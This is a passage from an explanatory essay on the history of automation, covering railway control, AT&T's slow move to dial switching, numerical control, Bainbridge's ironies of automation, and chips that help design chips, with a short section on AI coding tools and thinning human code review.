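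Beniger made a wider claim in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He defined control as "purposive influence towards a predetermined goal" (quoted by the economics blog Macroresilience). In his account, the crisis of control began with railway safety. Companies then found that they could not keep track of shipments, or match the movement of goods and money between manufacturers and retailers. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi's review of the book, Beniger dates the start to the 1830s and the main acceleration to the years after 1880, when factories began to produce goods in a fast, continuous flow. Manufacturers had to control production, distribution and consumption together, so Beniger counts standardised products, bureaucracy and advertising as information technology alongside the telegraph.

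According to the publisher's summary on Monoskop's *The Control Revolution* page, the book explains "why breakfast was invented". Automatic mills could roll far more oats than Americans wanted to eat. This put the millers in the position of Wiener's bottle manufacturer, but they found a way to sell the surplus by advertising oatmeal as a breakfast food. Beniger disagreed with writers who thought the great change was happening in their own time. In passages quoted in Whiki's *Beniger 1986*, he denies that the change peaked recently or has yet to peak, and he saw computers as a continuation of it.

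### What owners and states chose

Both theories start from speed, but the Western's trains were in danger of meeting head-on because the company had laid only one track. In December 1836 its engineers argued for a roadbed wide enough for two, and the company built much of the line that way but still laid only one. If it had laid a track for each direction, the Chester collision could not have happened.

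The company had a financial reason to accept the risk. It estimated that rails and other track materials cost about $9,200 a mile, so a second track across Massachusetts would have cost around $1.1 million. Interest on that sum, at the 5 per cent the company paid on its state loans, would have been more than $50,000 a year. The company told the legislature in 1842 that accidents had cost it $8,700 in damages over two years, with some claims still unsettled. This comparison omits the extra traffic a second track would have allowed, but such low compensation gave the owners little reason to build one quickly.

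A second track does not prevent collisions between trains going the same way. On 26 August 1871 an express ran into the back of a local train at Revere, outside Boston, killing about thirty people. The Eastern Railroad, which ran both trains, carried about 75,000 passengers a week in winter and 110,000 or more in summer, according to US Deadly Events' *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*. In *The Revere Revelation*, Charles Francis Adams Jr., a Massachusetts railroad commissioner, describes how the company ran its trains. They left stations late and out of order. The company sent the express driver out with only a spoken warning to look out for a train ahead, and no signal showed him how long ago it had passed. Few railways in the state had any rule about what crews should do with telegraphed orders.

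This is hard to reconcile with Chandler's argument. By his reasoning, the Eastern's speed and traffic should have produced careful management, as the Western, in the same state, had reorganised thirty years earlier. Chandler could reply that competition takes time to weed out bad methods, but if it takes thirty years, owners and governments can decide a great deal in the meantime.

Governments also helped to make the companies so large, so their size was not due to efficient management alone. Massachusetts bought a third of the Western's shares and lent it $4 million, and the city of Albany lent bonds worth another $1 million. Together they supplied about three-quarters of the money for the line. *How the Railroads Changed American Government* (2014) lists other forms of state help across the country, including monopoly rights, guarantees for railway bonds, tax exemptions and broad powers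 to take land.

The historian Richard White doubts that the managers were so efficient. La Vie des idées' *Disorder and the Contingent Paths*, a review of his book *Railroaded*, contrasts his account of the western American lines with that of the managerial school. He describes perpetual crisis and entrepreneurs who destroyed more than they created. His evidence concerns a later period and a different region, and a company can run its trains competently while ruining its investors. Still, his account is a good reason not to treat an organisation chart as proof that the organisation worked.

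Shalizi mainly criticises Beniger for saying little about the military and almost nothing about countries other than the United States. The Western gives some support to the point about the military. Its chief engineer, George Whistler, was a former army officer whom colleagues called Major, and the company may have borrowed part of its chain of command from the army. *The social and technological origins of the information society* applies Beniger's theory to England between 1830 and 1900, and examines transport, communication and information processing without assuming that technology determined the outcome. Macroresilience adds that many of the innovations were institutional, such as limited liability.

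Despite these objections, speed and management were linked. Fast trains created a problem, and accidents would continue until companies solved it. But speed did not determine who would solve it, how soon, or how many deaths the owners would tolerate first.

### Why control could catch up

By the 1870s, salaried managers ran the trains day to day, directors set the companies' aims, and legislatures could overrule both, though they seldom did so quickly. Railway workers could also stop the trains. Alan Trachtenberg writes that the great strike of July 1877 spread so widely that people feared a new civil war. He also quotes Adams, who called modern machinery "an incalculable force".

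Shalizi finds a feedback loop in Beniger's history, in which industry gave people a reason to improve their means of control, and better control let industry grow further. Railway companies needed better signals to run more trains, and once they had them, they could add more trains until they needed better signals again. This was positive feedback, but people still had to design each improvement. Each round needed inventors, new capital and often legislation, any of which could take years.

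Trains became faster and heavier slowly enough for people to study one accident and apply the lesson to the next generation of equipment. Meanwhile, the telegraph made warnings, which had travelled at the speed of a train, almost instantaneous in a single step. When the British law of 1889 was passed, forty-eight years after the collision at Chester, lawmakers were still dealing with the same basic danger of two trains on one piece of track. If trains had improved themselves during those years, the rules would have been out of date before Parliament passed them.

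## Telephone exchanges and electric factories: why automation took decades

Telephone companies had the machine they needed to automate their exchanges almost from the start, unlike railway companies, which took decades to make their trains safe partly because inventors first had to produce the brakes and signals. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in March 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, did not replace the operators at its last manual exchange until 4 June 1978.

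### How operators and switches connected a call

A typical exchange served up to 10,000 subscribers in the surrounding area, and all their lines ran to a switchboard. In a large exchange, a call usually passed through two operators. When a small lamp lit up to show that someone was waiting, the "A" operator asked what number the caller wanted. She then passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other subscriber and completed the connection by plugging in a wire. The "A" operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, or one every 12 to 18 seconds, and a "B" operator handled 800 to 1,000.

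Strowger supposedly had a grievance against operators because the local one was married to a competitor and was diverting Strowger's calls, a story that Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) repeat with caution in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

In the developed form of his system, every telephone had a rotary dial. Turning it sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to connect the two lines. In an exchange with 10,000 lines and four-digit numbers, the first digit narrowed the choice to 1,000 lines, the second to 100, the third to ten and the fourth to one. The switch replaced both operators on a local call but did not do all their work. Callers had to dial the number themselves, and the company had to find other ways to time calls, bill them and help confused callers.

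### Why AT&T waited

AT&T's original patents expired in 1894, and thousands of independent telephone companies entered the market. A few bought Strowger's equipment, mostly for small rural exchanges where round-the-clock service was hard to provide. AT&T began its own experiments in 1902 and studied the independents' exchanges in five cities in 1904. Its early trials failed. According to a 1937 company history quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, the equipment "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual".

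In 1917 AT&T's engineers finally advised its regional companies to install automatic switches in large cities, where they expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32 per cent of the company's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, but did not reach all of them until 1978.

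The engineers changed their minds partly because the machines had improved and partly because manual service got harder as cities grew. An exchange area with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. Operators had to learn more exchange names and reach more positions on the board, and more operators had to handle each call. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and over half its workers were operators. One writer warned in 1930 that if the company kept growing at the same rate, it would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

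AT&T had much to gain from automation, but Feigenbaum and Gross argue that it could not simply replace the operators, because nearly everything else in the business had developed around them. For example, callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T therefore put letters next to the numbers, so that callers could dial the first three characters of the name. The company also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges (sometimes in new buildings), and teach the public to dial, partly through short films at the cinema. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. Engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes, but preparing an exchange for this changeover usually took two or three years.

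Feigenbaum and Gross turn this argument into a simple model. A company carries out many activities, each of which needs some work of its own and some switching. The cost of one activity is

1 − (α/2)(s + t) − βm

where s is 1 if switching is automatic and 0 if it is manual, t is the same for the activity's own work, and m is 1 if the two match. Automating either task saves α/2, and having them match saves β. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. With everything manual, the activity costs 0.80. If the company automates only switching, the cost rises to 0.85, because it saves 0.15 on switching but loses 0.20 from the mismatch. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.50. Whenever β is larger than α/2, automating switching alone loses money even if the equipment is free. To get the full saving, the company has to pay to convert every activity.

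The model assumes that a mismatch is costly, so it cannot prove that a mismatch held AT&T back. The list of changes the company made and the shift in its workforce are better evidence. In the average city, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the changeover, while the company took on more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. It is harder to say how much of the early delay was organisational, because for years the automatic equipment was no better than a good operator.

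After 1919, the size of each city mattered most.

| City's population rank in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| Below 500 | 7% |

Feigenbaum and Gross explain this by assuming that the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, and therefore roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. On that assumption, automation saves 2,500 times as much in a city with 50,000 subscribers as in a town with 1,000. This probably overstates the difference, because operators connected only the calls people actually made. Between 1902 and 1937 the number of telephones in the country grew tenfold, but calls grew only sixfold. Still, small places clearly had less to gain. The last manual exchange was on Santa Catalina Island, off California, which had about 2,000 residents.

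American regulation of AT&T's monopoly does not seem to explain the delay. Regulators limited the company's return on capital, which gave it a reason to invest in expensive equipment that could justify higher charges. Automation was also slow in Britain, where it took from 1912 to 1976, and in Australia, where it took from 1912 to 1991, although government postal services ran the telephones in both countries. The comparison does not rule out monopoly as a cause, because the British and Australian services also faced little competition.

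### The operators

AT&T's regional companies decided for themselves when to automate, so similar places automated years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924. Lowell, the mill city ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences to measure what happened to women's jobs. They dated the changeovers using company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, then used census data to compare 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that had changed over by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not.

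Almost all operators were white, American-born women, and most were under 26. After a changeover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

To find out what happened to the existing operators, the economists had to follow them from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators over ten years. They then compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

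Operators whose city had changed over were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Women over 25 were hit hardest, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Operators of all ages who kept working were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paid occupation. A government survey published in 1933 found that, of 78 displaced operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year later, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 had done neither.

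High turnover probably reduced the harm to younger women. Company memos describe up to 40 per cent of operators leaving each year. At that rate, if every operator had been equally likely to leave, only 22 to 36 per cent would still have been there after the two or three years it took to prepare an exchange for automation. Those who stayed were more likely to be women who had made a career of the work and had the most to lose.

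Young women who entered the job market later did much better. The changeovers removed operating jobs equal in number to about 0.7 per cent of all young women in the group, but the share who were working did not measurably change. More of them became secretaries and typists, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and more worked in restaurants. These estimates are imprecise, however. Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out, at a loose standard of statistical confidence, that employment fell by as much as the number of lost operating jobs, and they cannot rule out that wages rose or fell by up to 10 per cent. In the cities where the Depression began most severely, employment did fall after a changeover.

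In the cotton industry, falling prices had led people to buy so much more cloth that mills needed more weavers. Telephone companies, however, usually raised their charges when they introduced dialling, so these women's new jobs had to come from other employers. This is why a city's wider economy mattered so much.

### The electric motor

The economic historian Paul David described a similar delay in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. The first owners to use electricity often replaced the engine with an electric motor and left everything else as it was. Machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

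Productivity rose much more once manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and design the building around that order. According to *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog summary of David's 1990 paper, this reorganisation took decades, and David thought such delays might be normal for technologies with many uses.

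Factory owners had an easier first step than AT&T. They could swap one source of power for another and get a small benefit straight away, whereas a telephone company could not install an automatic switch until its customers had dials. But the easy first step may also have kept owners from seeing how much more they could gain. An owner whose new motor worked well on the old shafts had little reason to pull down a sound building.

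### Do AI tools show the same lag?

In their study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross asked why AI had changed so little after ten years of enthusiasm, and suggested that companies faced the same problem of fitting it into existing work. Software companies have since become a good place to test this because they adopted AI early and keep detailed records of their output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started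 using AI, and allowed for general trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a comparison group.

The announcement made little difference. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they began using AI, and their output kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its target in April 2026, after ten months. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase in output. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

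The lag lasted months, much shorter than AT&T's. However, the company gave its staff unlimited access to commercial AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Earlier findings ranged from a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced open-source developers to gains of 21 to 56 per cent on isolated tasks.

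The gains resemble the older cases in two ways. They were concentrated in newer codebases and barely appeared in the oldest ones, much as a factory designed for steam gained less from electricity. The extra output also created a bottleneck in review, where each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reversed changes or had to fix them afterwards at the same rate as before, so quality had not visibly fallen as of April 2026. A merged pull request is only a step towards a product, so a company can double the number it merges without selling anything more. AI laboratories are a separate case because they use their own tools to build better ones.

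*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of less thorough review in a larger sample of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, but the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. They may have been paying less attention, but comments are a rough measure of that.

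AI agents may well continue to spread faster than motors or telephone switches did. An agent can use the same files, programs and review systems as a human employee, so a company does not have to put up a new building or give every customer a new device. Some earlier technologies also needed little reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions, and antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe without changing how they practised. They also cite a distinction between "point solutions", which fit into an existing task, and "system solutions", which require a new way of working. A coding agent looks like a point solution at first. It may even do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects an old billing system to a new one.

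This argument is strongest for work already done entirely on computers. It is weaker where a company needs a regulator's approval or someone must take responsibility for the result. Code review shows this difficulty. The company in the study could produce twice as many changes without redesigning anything, but it could not double its reviewers' attention. It had machines do more of the reviewing, so it avoided a long reorganisation partly by having people check less.

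### Who directed the change

AT&T's executives set the goal of automatic service, and regional managers decided when each exchange would change over. Regulators controlled prices, and Congress held hearings on the lost jobs. The operators could protest but had little power over the decision.

The telephone company could correct mistakes faster than they grew. A faulty selector might spoil some calls, and a badly planned changeover might inconvenience a city, but neither would spread to the next city unless managers repeated it. They had years between installations to learn. At the software company, reviewers had only a few months to adjust to twice the work. If they miss an error, other developers may build on it before anyone notices.

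AT&T's engineers learned from each automatic exchange, which made later ones easier to install. But the company had automated most of the largest cities first, so each later round tended to bring smaller savings, and the feedback loop weakened. Telephone switches did not help design better switches, and factory motors helped make new motors only by powering the factories that built them.

A manager could easily postpone a changeover. Lowell kept its operators for more than fourteen years after Lawrence had lost most of its own. Reversing a changeover was harder because the company would have had to hire and train a new workforce and replace the equipment. The more the network had grown since the changeover, the more operators it would have needed.

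The need to reorganise slowed automation, although nobody had intended it to and AT&T spent decades trying to remove it. The delay gave each city two or three years' warning and gave young women time to choose other work. It helped older operators little, because they had fewer other jobs open to them. In software companies, the need to reorganise slows AI agents less, because managers can introduce them without first rebuilding anything. In principle, managers can withdraw them just as quickly. But by April 2026, about 90 per cent of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied were labelled as written by AI. If its managers switched the tools off, staff would have to maintain a growing body of code that none of them wrote and that fewer of them now read closely.

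## Numerical control, process plants and robots: from operating machines to supervising them

AT&T's dial switches replaced most of the people who connected calls. In machine shops and chemical plants, automation more often kept workers at the machines but changed what they did. A machinist who had guided a cutting tool by hand now watched it follow instructions someone else had written, and a plant operator who had turned valves now sat in front of dials. These workers were usually still allowed to step in, though it is less clear that they were still able to.

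### How numerical control works

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts a block of metal into a part of the right shape and size. A machinist traditionally worked it with cranks and levers, and judged the cut by sight, sound and touch. In the 1930s and 1940s engineers built tracers, which followed a pattern while the cutter copied its shape. Car factories made so many of each part that they could build a special machine for it. Most machine shops, however, worked in small batches and needed tools that could switch from one job to the next.

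Numerical control met this need by storing the tool's movements as numbers. The historian David Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, describes the process, which has four main steps:

1. A programmer takes the dimensions from the engineering drawing and describes the part mathematically.
2. The programmer works out the path the cutter must follow, along as many as five axes (directions in which the tool or the workpiece can move or turn).
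3. The programmer breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of separate instructions and puts them on tape in a numerical code.
4. The machine's control unit reads the tape and turns the code into electrical signals, which drive the motors that move the table and the cutter.

For example, if a part has a rounded corner with a radius of 100 millimetres and the cutter has a radius of 10 millimetres, the centre of the cutter must follow an arc with a radius of 110 millimetres. If the machine can move only in straight lines, the programmer has to replace the arc with short chords. A chord of length s deviates from an arc of radius R by at most about s²/(8R), so to stay within 0.01 millimetres, each chord can be no longer than about 3 millimetres. A quarter-circle therefore takes about 60 moves, and a surface that curves in two directions takes far more.

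John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea of numerical control to the United States Air Force in 1949. He hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it, and the laboratory demonstrated the first machine in 1952. Few of its engineers had cut metal, and they soon found that writing the programs was harder than building the controls. Graduate students wrote the first programs by hand. In 1956 Douglas Ross of MIT devised a more general system called APT, in which the programmer added the details of each part to a ready-made skeleton program.

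### Why record-playback lost

General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller companies had developed a simpler method, called record-playback, in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced identical parts. The method needed no programmer or computer, and every instruction still came from the machinist.

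Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control partly because it took control of the machine's instructions away from the machinist. Machinists had long limited their output to protect their piece rates or avoid layoffs, which they could do because managers depended on their skill. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. The company's engineers, whose association had bitterly opposed the strike, began a secret project to automate machine tools soon afterwards. When they demonstrated record-playback to potential customers, one asked instead for "something that will do what we say". An engineer who had worked on both methods told Noble that numerical control gave management firm control of the process.

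There was also a strong technical case for numerical control. The Air Force wanted complex aircraft parts that required movement along four or five axes, which neither machinists nor record-playback could manage. Numerical control also promised larger savings on the templates and holding devices that shops had to make and store. The Air Force also paid for the technology, spending at least $62 million on it by 1959. From 1955 it committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. Until then, only one toolmaker had invested its own money in numerical control.

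Noble accepts these points and says he emphasises control because other accounts usually leave it out. He therefore treats control as one reason among several. The technical case explains why aircraft manufacturers needed numerical control, but not why ordinary shops never got the chance to buy record-playback for simpler parts. According to Noble, record-playback was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, as accurate as numerical control.

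The subsidy may explain this almost as well as the wish for control does. Toolmakers had little reason to develop a cheap machine for small shops while the Air Force was paying for expensive ones. The Air Force also pushed the industry to adopt APT as its standard, which Noble says held back simpler programming languages for a decade. His interviews are good evidence that some managers and engineers welcomed the chance to control machinists, but not that the same people would have chosen record-playback if the machinists had never gone on strike.

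Still, engineers could have automated machine tools without moving the decisions to an office. Rough Type's *The politics of programming* describes Specialmatic, a system invented by the engineer Felix Caruthers that let skilled machinists program a machine themselves with keys and dials.

### What happened on the shop floor

Managers who bought numerical control got less authority than they had hoped. Tools wear down, castings vary, and metal springs back when a machinist releases the clamp, so somebody has to keep adjusting the cut. The machines had override dials for this, and operators also used them to set their own pace. Noble found that operators often ran machines at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130 per cent of the speed they wanted, so that an operator who set the dial to 70 per cent would still run at 91 per cent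 of that speed. Others locked the dials, but then the shop could not turn out good parts.

Two factories with similar computer-controlled machines put different people in charge of the programs, which shows how much depended on the owners and the union. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit a program, so a programming fault on the night shift might stop a machine until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned programming and routinely rewrote the programs, though a programmer had to approve each new version before the factory kept it. Kongsberg had an unusually powerful union, and Norwegian law gave workers a right to information about new technology. The comparison does not show which factory was more productive.

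B. Kuttner, the president of a numerical control company, disputed Noble's account in a letter printed in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that most users were small shops making batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the switch to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book, replied by citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees owned 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment. Kuttner was probably wrong about who owned the machines. His point about machinists is more persuasive, because Noble had also found that managers who put unskilled people on the machines quickly regretted it.

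Even if each machine still needed a skilled person, industry as a whole could need fewer skilled people. *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers* (Kunst, 2019) argues that automation has reduced demand for skilled craftsmen around the world since the 1950s. As a result, there are fewer jobs in which people with little formal education can learn a valuable skill.

### Bright's levels and the pulp mill

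James Bright of Harvard Business School studied how much human work remained in the automated plants of the 1950s. Bright (1957), in *Myths and Fallacies of Automation*, said that there was no such thing as an automatic factory, only degrees of automation. According to Joseph Froomkin, in *Automation*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, Bright gave up trying to define automation and divided production technology into 17 levels. The lowest used only human labour, with or without hand tools. Further up were machines that selected the right action without human help. At the top, machines corrected their own performance or anticipated the adjustments they would need.

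A single factory usually combined several levels. Froomkin mentions a pipe mill that was described at the time as an automatic factory but was a series of different devices for moving steel along. Its crew fell from 20 to 9 while its output quadrupled, so output per worker rose almost ninefold.

Bright's work is best known for the idea that automation first raises the skill a job requires and then lowers it. The labour arbitrator S. Herbert Unterberger reported in *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques* that researchers broadly agreed on this pattern by 1963.

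| Stage of automation | What the operator does | Skill needed, compared with the old job |
|---|---|---|
| Installing and debugging | Spots faults early and makes delicate adjustments | More |
| Machine runs itself until something goes wrong | Monitors it, then steps in and takes control | More |
| Machine corrects itself or shuts itself down | Tells the right person about the fault | Less |

Unterberger saw such a change at a pulp mill, where the company and the union twice asked him to settle the grade of the same job. On his first visit, the operator ran two bleaching machines from the factory floor. He tested and adjusted the water, added chemicals, and worked in steam that was sometimes too thick to see through. The smell sometimes drove both men into an air-conditioned room. When Unterberger returned, the operator was sitting in a clean control room above the machines, wearing a white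 shirt. He now watched all six machines in the plant, copied readings from the instruments, and slowed or stopped the process if something went wrong.

The union argued that the operator deserved a higher grade because he was responsible for three times as many machines. The company replied that he had less responsibility, since he could no longer do much to prevent damage. He was not allowed to leave the control room to turn a valve, even if he knew from experience which one to turn. The two sides eventually dropped the case. The company probably read its own rules correctly, but by that reading the only operator left in the plant was there mainly to pay attention.

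### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are bad at supervising automatic systems. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can specify and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Experiments from the 1940s onwards showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator.

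A good controller can also hide a fault until it can no longer compensate for it. Suppose a tank has a growing leak, and an automatic valve lets in enough water to keep the level steady. The operator sees a normal level while the leak grows from 10 to 90 per cent of what the valve can supply. The level starts to fall only when the valve is fully open, so the operator doesn't learn about the leak until then.

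Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting in both directions. An operator who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot too. His corrections then create new errors, like those of Jenkin's overactive governor, and he cannot easily tell whether the plant or his own actions are causing the trouble.

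The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but someone who has to take over in an emergency has no time to do this. The process is also least likely to behave as usual in an emergency, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, despite having practised less for a long time.

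The danger may take a generation to appear. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had previously run them by hand, experience their successors would never have. Workers sometimes remedied this themselves. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

### How far the evidence supports her

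The argument depends on a person having to take over. If a plant can shut itself down safely and cheaply, an operator's lack of practice matters much less, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown then. She also reports that, in experiments, people controlled a single process better by hand but performed better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In emergencies involving the aircraft itself, pilots reported planning further ahead with the autopilot on, perhaps because they didn't also have to fly.

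Research on cars supports her account of monitoring. A review cited by Janssen and colleagues found that drivers using assistance systems were more likely to do other things, and so were less aware of the road and slower to respond to alerts. Before the first fatal crash involving a partly automated Tesla Model S, the driver had looked away from the road for a long time. Nobody knows why, although he may have trusted the system too much.

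These findings concern attention, and a driver can stop paying attention without forgetting how to drive. Loss of skill is harder to study, because researchers need to measure how well people work unaided both before and after they get used to automation. A 2025 study in Poland made this comparison for endoscopists whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. After the AI was introduced, the doctors found precancerous growths less often in examinations without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the difference, and it could not show whether the doctors would recover with practice. But these were experienced specialists who had used the AI for only a few months. If Bainbridge was right, doctors who had trained with it from the start would have more difficulty working without it.

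### Robots, firms and jobs

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that can weld, paint or move parts, so it extends numerical control from cutting metal to handling it. Research on robots and employment appears contradictory. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that employment fell in American areas more exposed to robots. Michael Koch and his co-authors found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots increased their workforce.

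Both results can be true because a firm with robots can take customers from firms without them. Suppose two firms in a town each employ 100 people and each make 1,000 parts a week. One buys robots that double output per worker, cuts its price, and raises its sales to 2,400 parts. It now needs 120 workers. The other firm's sales fall to 300 parts, and it keeps only 30 workers. A study of firms would find that the one with robots added 20 jobs, while a study of the town would find a loss of 50 jobs, even though total sales of parts rose 35 per cent.

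As with cotton cloth, the total depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. It also depends on where the losing firm is. If it is in another town, the first town gains jobs and the other loses them. Comparisons between firms are also hard to interpret, because a growing company may be more likely to buy robots and might have hired people anyway.

Numerical control raised similar expectations. One executive predicted in 1971 that some companies would die and others would grow very rapidly. Noble notes that small firms, which made up 83 per cent of the metalworking industry, had the most trouble paying for the new machines.

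Few of the factories in these studies came close to running without people. In the 1960s, Froomkin found only a few processes that needed nobody between the raw material and the finished product. People controlled the pace of the work even in most oil refineries, which were heavily automated. In the late 1970s, Noble visited four American plants where automatic conveyors linked groups of computer-controlled machines. The machines were often out of action and depended on skilled operators and maintenance crews.

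Some factories have since come much closer. The Japanese company FANUC uses its own robots to build more robots, in plants that can run for long periods with almost nobody on the floor. People still design the robots, decide how many to build, and repair the equipment.

### Authority without practice

Managers set the goals in all these workplaces, although machinists at Kongsberg had a real say in how to meet them. Numerical control moved many smaller decisions from the shop floor to the office. This gave a few people more authority over the work, at least on paper, and the machines remained under human direction.

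Errors could grow faster than people could correct them. A badly set tool can ruin a part in seconds, but the damage normally stops there. Some failures in a pressurised water reactor also develop within seconds, with far worse consequences. Bainbridge concluded that such plants need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build them if this is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable. Where operators have several minutes to diagnose the problem, they can shut the process down themselves.

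Machine tools can improve their own production more directly than power looms could, because manufacturers use them to make all machinery, including other machine tools. Robots that build robots form a similar loop. But engineers still had to design each new model and write its programs, which limited how much one generation could improve the next. The productivity figures Froomkin quotes show no runaway acceleration in the early years. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 1948 to 1961, compared with 4.6 per cent from 1919 to 1929.

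The consequences of stopping a machine varied widely. A shop could switch off a milling machine and lose a few hours' work, but a pilot cannot shut down an aircraft in flight. If operators have lost their skills, a company may also be unable to return to manual control, even though its managers still have the authority to order it. Managers can easily miss this loss of skill because production figures look normal while the automation works.

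Companies can slow the decline by giving operators some time at the controls on every shift, or by training them on simulators. Bainbridge points out that a simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise solving unfamiliar problems. She suggests that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get few chances to learn from real faults.

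## Computer chips designed with computer chips: a self-improving technology that did not run away

Machine tools can cut parts for other machine tools, but computer chips contribute more to their own improvement because they also do much of the work of designing and testing their successors. From the early 1970s, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Chips were probably the industrial technology before AI most likely to run away, but the doubling rate stayed about the same for over forty years, while chipmakers hired more and more people to maintain it.

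### How chips help to make chips

Intel's first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. A large modern chip has tens of billions. An engineer who placed one transistor a minute, without sleeping, would need about 19,000 years to place 10 billion. Computers now do most of this work, and they help at each stage of making a chip:

1. Design. Engineers describe what the chip should do in something like a programming language. Software turns the description into a network of logic circuits, then searches for positions and wiring that keep signals fast and power use low, which is a form of automated optimisation.
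2. Simulation. Engineers run the design on other computers to find mistakes before they pay for a first batch. They can't test everything. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, so they choose which cases to try and prove some properties mathematically.
3. Fabrication. A machine prints the circuit on a silicon wafer by shining light through a patterned mask. The light blurs very small features, so software distorts the pattern in advance to cancel the blur. Computers also measure each layer and adjust the machines for the next wafers, which is negative feedback.

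A better chip helps with all of this, but its successor is also harder to design. Suppose that doubling the number of transistors doubles a computer's power. The next chip has twice as many transistors to simulate, so the simulation takes about as long as the last one did. A wafer can also take two or three months to pass through a factory, and a faster computer does little to speed up the chemical processes involved.

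### Weak and strong recursion

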